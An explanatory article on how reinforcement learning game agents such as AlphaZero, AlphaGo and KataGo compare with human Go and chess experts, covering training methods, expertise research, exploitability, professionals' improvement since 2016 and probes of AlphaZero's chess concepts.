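# Human experts and reinforcement learning agents at strategic games: how they compare, and when a learned strategy can be trusted

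## How learning agents and human experts choose their moves

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it try actions and giving it a numerical reward. The agent shifts towards the actions that earned more. Strategic games suit this method because their rules are exact and the final result supplies the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists superhuman results for such agents in board games, poker and fast video games, meaning that they were stronger than the best people in ordinary play. The most famous of these results came in Go, an East Asian game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Experts in computer games had thought such a win was at least ten years away, according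 to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026).

Superhuman programs sometimes lose, even to weak players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks that beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program open to the public. An amateur who learns one capturing pattern from that work can beat it too. The same amateur would lose to any professional, and the professional would lose an ordinary game to KataGo, so no single ranking fits all three. Comparing how KataGo and human experts choose their moves helps explain how it can be both so strong and so fragile.

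### The training cycle

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, set the pattern that most later Go and chess agents follow. It combines a neural network (a very large formula whose parameters are numbers that training adjusts) with a procedure for looking ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible move. The other is a value estimate, a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result of the game from that position. The parameters start out random, so at first neither output is useful.

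Before each move the agent runs a tree search. The search starts from the position on the board, follows a line of moves and replies, and adds one new position at the end of the line. The network then evaluates the new position, and that number goes into the running average of every move that led there. Then the search starts again from the top. Each pass counts as one visit, and AlphaZero made about 800 of them per move during training. At every fork the search has to pick which move to follow. For KataGo, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule: follow the move with the highest score, where

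score = V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average estimated value of the positions already examined after that move, P is the probability the policy gave the move, n is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves available from the same position. Suppose N is 100. A move with P = 0.5 and 80 visits gets a bonus of about 0.07 added to V. An untried move with P = 0.05 gets a bonus of 0.55, so the search will probably try it soon. An untried move with P = 0.001 gets about 0.01, and the search may never try it.

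When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new and usually better policy. If the network gave one move 50% and another 30%, but 560 of 800 visits went to the second because the first kept leading to bad positions, the second now has 70%. The agent picks its move from these new probabilities. It plays both sides of the game this way, which is called self-play. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

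Each position from the game now comes with two training targets, the search probabilities π and the result z. Silver and colleagues adjust the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate v. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the error is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term shrinks as the network's policy p approaches the search probabilities. The third penalises large parameters, a standard way to keep a network from fitting noise in the data. The search then uses the adjusted network, starts from better guesses and produces better targets for the next round of adjustments. Training AlphaZero took 700,000 adjustments, each using 4,096 positions, and 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours.

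This cycle uses no human games or outside opponents, so the network learns about the positions that copies of itself tend to reach. If neither side steers towards some kind of position, the network gets few examples of it and few losses to correct a wrong value estimate there. Designers try to widen the range of positions. During training, for example, Wu replaced a quarter of the policy's weight at the start of a full search with random noise, so that unlikely moves got some visits. This noise helps to uncover single surprising moves, but it does much less to replace an opponent with a different style, who might pursue an odd plan for fifty moves.

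DeepMind's AlphaGo first trained on thousands of human games and used two networks, one to choose moves and one to predict the winner. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began from random play with a single network. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that, after three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Outside DeepMind, Facebook built a Go replication called ELF OpenGo, and volunteers pooled their computers for Leela Zero, which has a chess counterpart, Leela Chess Zero. Wu's KataGo passed ELF's strength after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using roughly a fiftieth of the computation. This was partly because its network also learns to predict who will own each point on the board, which helps it identify where a lost game went wrong.

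### How experts find a move

A chess master also has a sense of which moves are worth considering, a judgement of how good a position is, and some ability to look ahead. Psychologists have argued for eighty years over how much each contributes.

In experiments from 1938 to 1943, reported in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, de Groot (1978) showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as if in a tournament. His subjects included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. On one position he compared five grandmasters with five experts, strong players below master level. The grandmasters' deepest lines averaged 6.8 half-moves (moves by one side) and the experts' 6.6. The grandmasters considered an average of 4.2 different first moves and the experts 3.4. But the grandmasters chose better moves, averaging 8.2 on his scale of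 move quality to the experts' 5.2. Four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game with their moves, and none of the experts found a winning move. De Groot's explanation was that a master recognises the type of position and knows at once in which direction to search.

If that is right, the difference should appear within seconds, before anybody has had time to calculate. So de Groot showed players positions for between two and fifteen seconds and asked them to reconstruct each one from memory. Euwe and de Groot himself each scored 93% of the possible points, an expert scored 68%, and a weaker club player scored 51%. This is weak evidence on its own, because there was only one player per class and de Groot was one of them.

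Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test and added a now-famous control, in which the pieces were placed at random. After five seconds with a real middle-game position of about 25 pieces, their master placed about 16 correctly, a good amateur 8 and a beginner 4. On the random boards, the master's advantage vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Masters, then, do not have better memories in general. Chase and Simon proposed that a master stores a position as a handful of "chunks", familiar groups of four or five pieces linked by relations such as attack and defence. They used pauses of two seconds or more between placements to find where one chunk ended and the next began. They too had only three subjects, but their results on random boards show that a human expert's quick perception also depends on positions resembling those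 met in practice.

The claim that masters look no further ahead than weaker players has held up less well. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave de Groot's position to 48 Swiss players in four classes. The depth of the deepest line did not differ reliably between classes, much as de Groot had found, but the average depth did. Masters averaged 5.0 half-moves and the weakest class 2.9, a gain of about 0.6 for every 200 rating points. Masters also considered fewer first moves, 3.2 on average against 6.5 for players two classes below. Using more complex positions, Campitelli and Gobet later found a strong effect of skill on depth, with some figures for strong masters ten times those of earlier studies. Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, found that grandmasters and international masters search faster than weaker players, but still judged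 that de Groot's overall conclusions stood. The effect of skill on depth seems to depend largely on whether the position rewards calculation. De Groot's test of ten players on his position was poorly suited to detecting a modest difference.

Chess is too complicated for anyone to measure a player's planning precisely, so *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler game, four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The researchers built a computer model that scores positions by counting features such as three pieces in a row, searches the most promising lines first, discards poor ones, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. They fitted the model to each person's moves to estimate how far ahead that person planned. Thirty people played over five sessions and gained about 90 points on the Elo rating scale. The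 researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, while the quality of the players' scoring of positions declined slightly. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

These depths are inferred from a model, and they are greater than the depths people report. Several checks still support the model. It predicted response times and eye movements, and observers who tried to tell its play from human play were right only 55% of the time. When people had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, they planned deeper but overlooked more, and played no better.

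Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, relate this work to the old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from looking ahead. The two explanations now seem less opposed. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that better players were also better at remembering specifically the features that matter for scoring a position. They suggested that faster recognition lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time, and so plan deeper. They expect knowledge of important features to matter more in chess and Go, where many of these features are not obvious, than in the game they studied.

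Human experts and AlphaZero both use quick judgement to narrow their search. Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like" than Stockfish's, since it examined 80 thousand chess positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million. But the masters in Gobet's sample mentioned an average of 58 positions in about eleven minutes. People rely on recognition far more than any program of this kind does.

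### Ways of comparing the two

The obvious comparison is a match, and the usual way to summarise many matches is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, the expected score of A, counting a draw as half a point, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76. After the games, a player's rating rises if they did better than expected and falls if they did worse. Draws make the scale harder to read. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in its first 100-game match with Stockfish, which by the formula corresponds to a lead of only about 100 points. In a later set of 1,000 games, which Scientific American reported, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest, which corresponds to a lead of about 50.

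Elo also gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a case in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as with KataGo, the professional and the amateur. The ratings also depend on who played the games used to calculate them. The curves that Silver and colleagues published for AlphaZero's progress came from games between programs at one second per move.

Researchers can also compare players move by move. A strong program (an engine) analyses a game, and researchers count how often the player's choice agrees with the engine's, or how much winning chance each move gives away by the engine's estimate. This yields far more data than the game's result and can be used to compare players who never met. But where the engine's evaluation is wrong, a correct human move counts as a mistake. Agreement with the engine also doesn't show how a player found the move. Ciancarini and Pareschi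 (2026) built this caution into their survey of chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*

Another approach is to change the board size, a rule or the starting position and see how much of the skill remains. Chase and Simon tested human memory this way, using randomly arranged chess boards. Many Go programs cannot be tested on new board sizes or rules because these are fixed in the code, though KataGo, which trained on several sizes and rule sets, is an exception. A person who falls for a trick can think about it overnight and avoid it the next day, but the parameters of an AlphaZero-style agent normally stay fixed after training, so the trick keeps working until someone retrains the network.

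Learning agents also practice far more than people do. KataGo's first main run took 4.2 million games of self-play, and Scientific American puts AlphaZero's total at around 60 million. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would reach about 180,000. The agents are much stronger than people by the end of training, but people learn far more from each game. The four-in-a-row players improved measurably within 100 games. However, people also start with a lifetime of other experience, and chess players have centuries of books to draw on.

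### Exploitability and calibrated trust

All of these measures can miss the weakness that the amateur exploits in KataGo. The concept that captures it is exploitability: how much a policy loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through. Score a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and take a player who chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Against an opponent who picks all three equally often, this player breaks even, since every choice wins, ties and loses a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays paper, rock loses 40% of the time, scissors wins 30%, and the rest are ties:

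0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.1

The player loses 0.1 per game on average to an opponent who always plays paper. Always playing rock would break even against this player and always playing scissors would lose, so paper is the best reply, and the player's exploitability, the average loss to the best reply, is 0.1. A player who picks all three moves equally often has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can do better than break even. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. All three players break even on average against an opponent who picks each move equally often, so their results against that opponent would not distinguish them, even after a million games.

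Go and chess have far too many possible strategies for anyone to compute the best reply to an opponent. Researchers can instead train an adversarial policy, an agent whose only purpose is to beat one particular opponent. Its win rate gives a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability, but a failure is harder to interpret because there may be a better attack that nobody has found.

Someone deciding whether to follow an agent's advice needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the agent where it is reliable and not elsewhere. If an agent recommends a good move in 99 of 100 ordinary positions but only 10 of 100 positions of some rare kind, a person who always follows it will do very well on average but play bad moves in most of the rare positions, while a person who always distrusts it will reject good advice almost every time. A calibrated user follows the agent in ordinary positions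 and checks its advice in the rare ones. This requires telling the two apart during play, and an Elo rating doesn't help because it averages over whatever positions happened to come up.

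## Go: what professionals learned from AlphaGo and its successors

During the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, the top player of the previous decade, some of the world's strongest Go players could not tell AlphaGo's best moves from its mistakes. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), set out the terms in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. The match would be five games in Seoul without a handicap, for a prize of one million dollars. Each side would have two hours of thinking time, followed by three countdown periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo won every game except the fourth. Its 37th move in game 2 and Lee's 78th move in game 4 became the most famous of the match.

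### Moves 37 and 78

At move 37 AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the side towards the centre. A shoulder hit presses the opponent's stone down towards the edge, so the attacker gains influence over the centre while the defender gets the territory underneath. Players learn from childhood to make this exchange only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, which is usually thought to give the defender too much territory.

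Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers, who was in Seoul and recalled that players suspected the operator of misplacing the stone. His colleague Lucas Baker, who was explaining the games to staff in DeepMind's London office, paused and then tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen the move. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room with Baker, remembers an hour or two of guessing at AlphaGo's plan. Fan Hui, a professional watching in Seoul, found the move odd at first and then beautiful.

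Professionals also disagreed about why Lee lost the game. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean player of the highest professional rank (9-dan), blamed mistakes that Lee made during the countdown periods. Another 9-dan, commenting on an American stream, found almost no mistakes by Lee, according to a forum post by Shenoute in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*. If the second player was right, human standards for judging play were missing something, because Lee lost a game that he played almost without error by those standards.

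In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf (2016) noticed on the day of the game that move 37 belonged to a longer plan. At move 13, AlphaGo had played elsewhere, although professionals would first have extended along the bottom. At move 15, it had made a small threat that people usually save for much later. Move 37 made these earlier moves work together, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. KataGo's later analysis also supports the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played the same move.

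*The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017) puts the odds that a human player would choose move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Such an estimate is possible because AlphaGo first trained on human games. With odds that low, AlphaGo cannot have found the move by imitating people. Either self-play had raised the move's probability, or the search visited it often enough to reveal its value. The convention against fifth-line shoulder hits was based on what had worked in human games, but people had tried the move so rarely that there was little evidence for the convention in this position.

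In game 4, three days later, it was AlphaGo that misjudged a surprising move. Playing Black, it had built a large framework in the centre, an area loosely surrounded but not secured. Lee planned to take territory, let AlphaGo build, and then break in. A commentator quoted in the American Go E-Journal thought he had been trying this since game 2. At move 78 Lee wedged a stone into the framework. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan commentating for DeepMind, called the move brilliant.

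AlphaGo answered Lee's wedge with a mistake that its value estimate did not reflect at first. NPR's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's account that the mistake came at move 79, when the estimated chance of winning was around 70%, and that the estimate dived at move 87, after AlphaGo had taken three more turns. Anyone relying on the estimate at move 79 would have thought that AlphaGo was comfortably ahead. Hassabis's account also implies that AlphaGo had a better reply to the wedge and missed it.

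The way the search divides its visits is part of the explanation. Hassabis told the BBC, in an interview cited by the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, that AlphaGo had given Lee's move an extremely small probability. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude, a strong British amateur, recalls the figure as less than 1 in 10,000 and points out that the search would hardly have examined the move before Lee played it. Under KataGo's scoring rule, which resembles AlphaGo's, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would get a bonus of only about 0.011 even after 10,000 visits.

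This explains why AlphaGo was unprepared, but not what happened on the turns that followed. Once Lee's stone was on the board, every search started from a position that included it, yet AlphaGo did not detect the danger until move 87. Its value estimates for the positions after the wedge were probably wrong too, or the search kept missing the line of play that would have corrected them.

AlphaGo then played several strange moves that lost points. Mile Gu, a researcher in Singapore quoted by 9to5Google, attributed them to AlphaGo's objective of maximising its chance of winning. When every sensible move would probably lose, AlphaGo chose moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent found the one correct answer. Lee found the answers, and AlphaGo fell further behind.

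By game 5, commentators had seen AlphaGo play an odd move that was excellent and several that were bad. When it played another odd one at move 48, Redmond compared it to the mistake in game 4, while Hassabis wrote that it might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won a close game after 280 moves, but the win doesn't show who was right about move 48.

Lee had an advantage over AlphaGo because he could adjust between games. DeepMind used the same version throughout the match, according to a developer's remark relayed in Shenoute's forum thread. The Korean 9-dan Song Taegon thought after game 4 that Lee had begun to read AlphaGo better. Song may have been right, but one win in five games is weak evidence.

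### Decision quality and novelty since 1950

Professionals started borrowing from AlphaGo almost immediately. A year after the match, Google DeepMind (2017) published comments from two world champions. Shi Yue said that AlphaGo had brought many new elements to the game, and Zhou Ruiyang said that no move now seemed impossible. DeepMind chose which comments to publish. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver says that AlphaGo Zero, during its 40 days of training, rediscovered the standard corner sequences, called joseki, that people had refined over centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

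Players could replay AlphaGo's published games, but they couldn't use it to analyze positions of their own. They could do this with Leela Zero and other strong programs, which came out from 2017 onwards. According to a comment on the writer Henrik Karlsson's website, Minkyu Shin and two co-authors hold that Leela Zero helped players more because it showed the reasoning behind its moves.

To find out whether professionals' moves actually improved, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million of them. The moves came from games played between 1950 and 2021, and the researchers used only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work had found most of the learning from AI. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and simulated 10,000 continuations. The researchers then compared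 KataGo's estimated win rate after its own move with its estimate after the human's move:

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move leads to a 55% chance of winning and the professional's move leads to 52%, the professional's move scores 97. A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred in some earlier game but the first ten had not, move 10 was the novel move. The novelty index is 60 minus that move's number, so an earlier novel move gives a higher score.

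Decision quality stayed roughly level for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty jumped at the same time. This was in spite of a steady pull in the other direction, because a growing database leaves fewer unseen sequences. The researchers then estimated how quality depended on the period and on whether a move was the novel one, adjusting for the player and the move number. Their coefficients give these averages, in percentage points of win rate relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI:

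| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| The game's novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AI, professionals' novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than their other moves. Afterwards the gap was about 0.1. Novel moves therefore improved the most, but they make up only about one in sixty of the moves studied, so their extra gain of half a point adds less than 0.01 to the average. Nearly all of the improvement came from other moves. The paper's title suggests a larger role for novelty. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions, and new ideas may have improved the moves that came after them.

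A competitive player could see little real improvement in these numbers. A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move is much smaller than the swings that decide most games between people. KataGo's win rates also come from training in which both sides play like KataGo. An engine can turn a small opening advantage into a win, whereas two people will probably make larger mistakes later that outweigh it. The study stops at move 60, before most of the fighting. Scientific American wrote that the gain may not be enough to beat superhuman programs consistently.

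The gain per move looks small, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If the gains added up, a player would lose about 18 percentage points less over the opening, which would matter a great deal against an opponent who had not improved. They probably don't add up exactly, but the total is clearly larger than the figure per move suggests. Rivals were studying the same programs, so a professional could play better and still win no more often. Because the analysis adjusts for each player, the result also doesn't come merely from stronger newcomers replacing weaker veterans. The data support the conclusion that professionals' openings improved by KataGo's standards, but they don't cover the rest of the game.

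### Memory or understanding

Shin and colleagues found evidence that memorising KataGo's moves without understanding them does not fully explain why professionals' openings improved. When they removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves showed a similar rise in quality. Professionals' replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

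Move quality rose for moves 21 to 50 as well as for the first 20. More than half of all novel moves come before move 10, and by move 21 the sequence is new in 99% of games, so a player at move 30 is almost certainly in a position that nobody in the database has faced.

To test whether professionals were copying new sequences from engines, the researchers generated 600,000 moves of AI play and added them to the database as though they had been played just before the breakthrough. If professionals were copying, many human novelties would no longer have counted as new, but the trend in novelty hardly changed.

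These tests rule out the possibility that players memorised whole games, but they are weaker at ruling out the kind of memorisation that Go players actually practise. A joseki is a sequence of moves in one corner, so a player can use a memorised one at move 30 even when the whole-board position is new. The study would count this as a good decision in an unfamiliar position. A player may also have memorised a move that differs from KataGo's first choice, since it could be KataGo's second choice or Leela Zero's first. The 600,000 added moves amount to about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, a small sample of what professionals could have seen at home.

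Choosing the right joseki for the rest of the board still takes judgement, and Shin and colleagues had only the recorded moves, so memory and understanding are hard to separate here. In a clearer test, professionals would see positions where a familiar local pattern calls for an unfamiliar answer, and would explain their choice before seeing the engine's.

Strong players seem to do more than copy engines' moves. The amateur who commented on Karlsson's website, a mid-level dan player, thinks casual players give a misleading picture because they mostly look for the moves where their winning chance dropped. He points to Redmond's video analyses, where Redmond follows the engine's alternatives deep into their variations and relates them to similar positions he knows. In Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*, Mok Jin-seok, head coach of the South Korean national team, says players have to accept AI and "make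 it their own". He thinks Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, absorbs its moves better than other professionals.

### Tension across the board

If professionals have learned from engines, it may show in the kinds of positions they create as well as in their individual moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks for this by measuring how much unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, which it calls strategic tension. A player can handle each fight separately when tension is low, but when it is high, a stone played on one side of the board may decide whether a group survives on the other.

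Their method begins with KataGo's ownership map, which gives every point on the board a number from −1 to +1 predicting who will control it at the end. From this they divide the board into groups of connected stones and contested zones, meaning empty areas whose future owner is uncertain. They then place an extra stone on a random empty point, see how the predicted ownership of each group and zone changes, and repeat this many times. Two areas are linked if their ownership tends to change at the same time. The strength of the link between areas i and j is

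w(i,j) = F(d) × |average of Δᵢ × Δⱼ| × √(Eᵢ × Eⱼ) / 19

Here Δ is the change in an area's predicted ownership, 19 is the width of the board, and F(d) shrinks as the distance between the areas grows. E depends on the kind of area. For a link between two groups, E is larger when a group has few empty points next to it, which makes the group easier to capture. For a zone, E grows with the zone's size.

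The links form a matrix (a table of numbers), and the tension is its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly a disturbance can spread from link to link. Two areas joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w. If a third area is linked to both with the same strength, the tension is 2w. If the third area is instead linked only to a fourth, also with strength w, the tension stays at w because the two fights are separate.

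Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional tournament games from 1980 to 2026. The total rose over the period. A straight line fitted to it accounts for 64% of the variation (R² = 0.643), and chance alone would produce a trend this strong about twice in a thousand tries (p = 0.002). But the line was fitted to twelve averages, each covering up to four years and about 150 games, so it doesn't show how much individual games vary. A straight line also can't show when the rise began.

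The averages were fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to climb around 2008, about eight years before AlphaGo played Lee, peaked in 2016 to 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise with an earlier generation of programs such as Crazy Stone, which introduced a form of tree search around 2006. This explanation seems doubtful for professional play. By DeepMind's account, AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional, and it's not obvious why professionals in 2008 would have changed their style to follow programs they could beat. A change in the mix of players, countries or tournaments could also have started the rise. The peak after 2016 fits the influence of AI much better than the start of the rise does.

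Other evidence also suggests that the later rise in tension reflects a change of style. Among amateurs, tension falls as skill increases. Beginners produce more of it than random play does, because they fight at close quarters and leave many weak groups. If professionals had only continued to improve in the same way, the tension in their games should have fallen too. Instead, it has risen towards the level in Leela Zero's games, which is slightly higher than in professional games since 2016. Professionals did not make this change by copying Leela Zero's surface habits. Compared with their predecessors, they now play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones, and their games contain more captures.

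The extra complexity is still hard for people to handle. In balanced positions, professionals' error rates rise steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while those of engines in computer tournaments seem to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that limited human working memory is one reason. Tiredness and time pressure also grow as a game goes on, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of complexity. Even so, the result is relevant to the improvement that Shin and colleagues found, because the 60 moves they studied mostly leave out the late middle game. Professionals may have learned to reach engine-like positions before learning to play them as accurately as an engine.

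### Agreement with the engine

Shin Jin-seo chooses the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Top professionals as a group do so over a third of the time, according to a 2023 study of the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go) cited by Live in the Future. Live in the Future also reports that the first 50 moves are often identical to what AI suggests.

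These percentages are hard to interpret. In Shin and colleagues' data, professionals matched KataGo about 40% of the time, and most of the years covered came before any superhuman program existed. Shin Jin-seo does not agree with engines less than those earlier professionals did. The figures come from different parts of the game, and probably from different engines with different amounts of search. Some moves are also forced, and any professional would find them, while other positions offer five moves of nearly equal value. A player who picks the engine's second choice in such a position counts as disagreeing, though the difference may be a tenth of a percentage point. Showing that professionals have come to copy engines would require applying the same engine, with the same settings, to the same stage of games from before and after 2016.

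A more serious problem is that the decision-quality index rates moves with KataGo, the same engine professionals study with. Suppose two opening moves are equally good, but KataGo overrates the first by two points. Before professionals study with KataGo, they prefer the second move and score 98. Afterwards they switch to the first and score 100, although they play no better. Every preference that players pick up from the engine would raise their scores in the same way, whether or not the preference is sound.

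Shin and colleagues left out the moves that match KataGo's, but this only partly solves the problem. The remaining moves are still scored by KataGo, and a player who has learned its style will tend to choose moves that it rates highly even when they aren't its top choice. The flat line before 2016 is open to the same doubt, because the index would miss any improvement between 1950 and 2015 that KataGo's ratings don't reflect. Cerioli and colleagues have a related difficulty, because they calculate tension from KataGo's ownership map. They checked the map against Leela Zero, but Leela Zero was trained by much the same method, so the two programs could share a mistake.

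The grades are still useful. KataGo is much stronger than any professional in ordinary play, so most of its grades in ordinary openings are probably right, and a professional who follows them probably gains. The grades are least reliable when the differences between them are small and in kinds of position that were rare in its training.

Results of games between people provide a check that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluation. Live in the Future gives Shin Jin-seo an Elo rating of 3,697, 157 points above Lee Sedol's in 2016. By the Elo formula, that lead gives an expected score of about 71%. Comparing ratings ten years apart is risky because each one measures a player against the opponents of the time. A single exceptional player also tells us little about the profession. A better test would be whether the professionals whose graded moves improved most also began to beat their rivals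 more often. If they did, the index would be measuring more than conformity to the engine's choices.

### What players say they gained and lost

Lee believes the improvement is real and very large. In a public conversation in September 2026, covered by the Korean reporter 장 (2026) in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, he described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo as that between heaven and earth. He said he would now need handicap stones to play Shin, and attributed the gap to AI's enormous progress. Some of it must also come from his lack of practice, since he retired in 2019. But Lee, who won 50 titles, has never been known for modesty, so he is probably not just being humble.

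He also said that understanding about three out of ten of the AI's moves is enough to make someone a top-ranked player. If he's right, the best professionals use engines without understanding most of the moves they recommend, and the professionals' relative strength depends on how much they do understand. Lee thinks this understanding has grown. He said that after several years of study, players have begun to play a distinctly human kind of Go again, using AI patterns as a starting point for their own ideas.

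Lee has been gloomier elsewhere. In *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, a 2024 interview in The Asia Business Daily, he complained that AlphaGo had no sense of the rhythm of a game and compared learning from AI to looking at the answer sheet. He told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art, as quoted in a forum post by towforce (2026), *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*. In his book, he asks what a professional is for in a game with a predetermined answer, according to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*. Even a player much stronger than Lee was in 2016 could have lost what he valued in the game.

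Strong teachers used to be scarce, but now anyone with a decent computer can train against a superhuman opponent at home. Fanatical Futurist (2026) links this wider access to the growing number of women climbing the rankings. In March 2026, Lee said that AI teaching could make the game easier to take up, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*.

Shin Jin-seo belongs to the generation that grew up with these programs. In January 2019, aged 18, he lost to the Korean program HanDol and told Aju News that there was a big difference in judgement and that professionals his age would find it difficult to win even if they worked hard. 김 (2026) reports in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신* that after his three-game match against KataGo in July 2026, Shin said he was now sure that he had narrowed the gap with AI, but not that he had beaten it.

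Even the best players find many of the AI's moves hard to understand. According to the MIT Technology Review article in towforce's post, neither Shin nor Kim, another top professional, understands all of them, and Kim says the AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". An engine shows Kim a move, a win rate and a line of likely replies, and she has to work out the general idea behind them. In chess, researchers have since tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero and teach them directly to grandmasters.

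## Chess: teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so nothing in its training guaranteed that its network would represent the ideas chess players use, such as king safety or the value of a rook. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that the network represents many of them anyway. They examined the network itself, whereas Go professionals had to guess at the ideas behind an engine's moves. A later team used related methods to look for ideas in AlphaZero's network that people don't have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

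### Human concepts inside the network

AlphaZero's network processes a position in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations, and the last layers produce the policy and the value estimate. To look for a human concept in the activations, McGrath and colleagues first wrote the concept as a function. The function for having both bishops gives 1 if the player to move has both and 0 otherwise, while the function for mobility gives a score. They wrote 116 functions of their own and took others from Stockfish 8's evaluation of positions.

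For each concept, they trained a probe, a weighted sum of one layer's activations that predicts the function's value. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. If a probe predicts well, the layer contains the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract. Probes for many concepts did badly when given the raw position or the activations of a network with random parameters. For those concepts, training must have made the information easier to extract.

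The researchers repeated this for every layer at many points in training. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. They also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from a handful of human concepts, to see how much weight each one had. Material (the total worth of each side's pieces) and space already had some weight after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only after about 32,000 steps. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those in beginners' books after 128,000 steps.

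Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, judged the same period from games between AlphaZero versions, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and it lost all 100 of its games to the version at 32,000 steps. In the later versions, he mostly noticed better judgement of king safety and of which attacks would succeed. His conclusions from the games agree well with the results from the probes.

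However, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Probes could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score in AlphaZero's early layers but not at the end of the network's main stack of layers, and the score had almost no weight in the value estimate.

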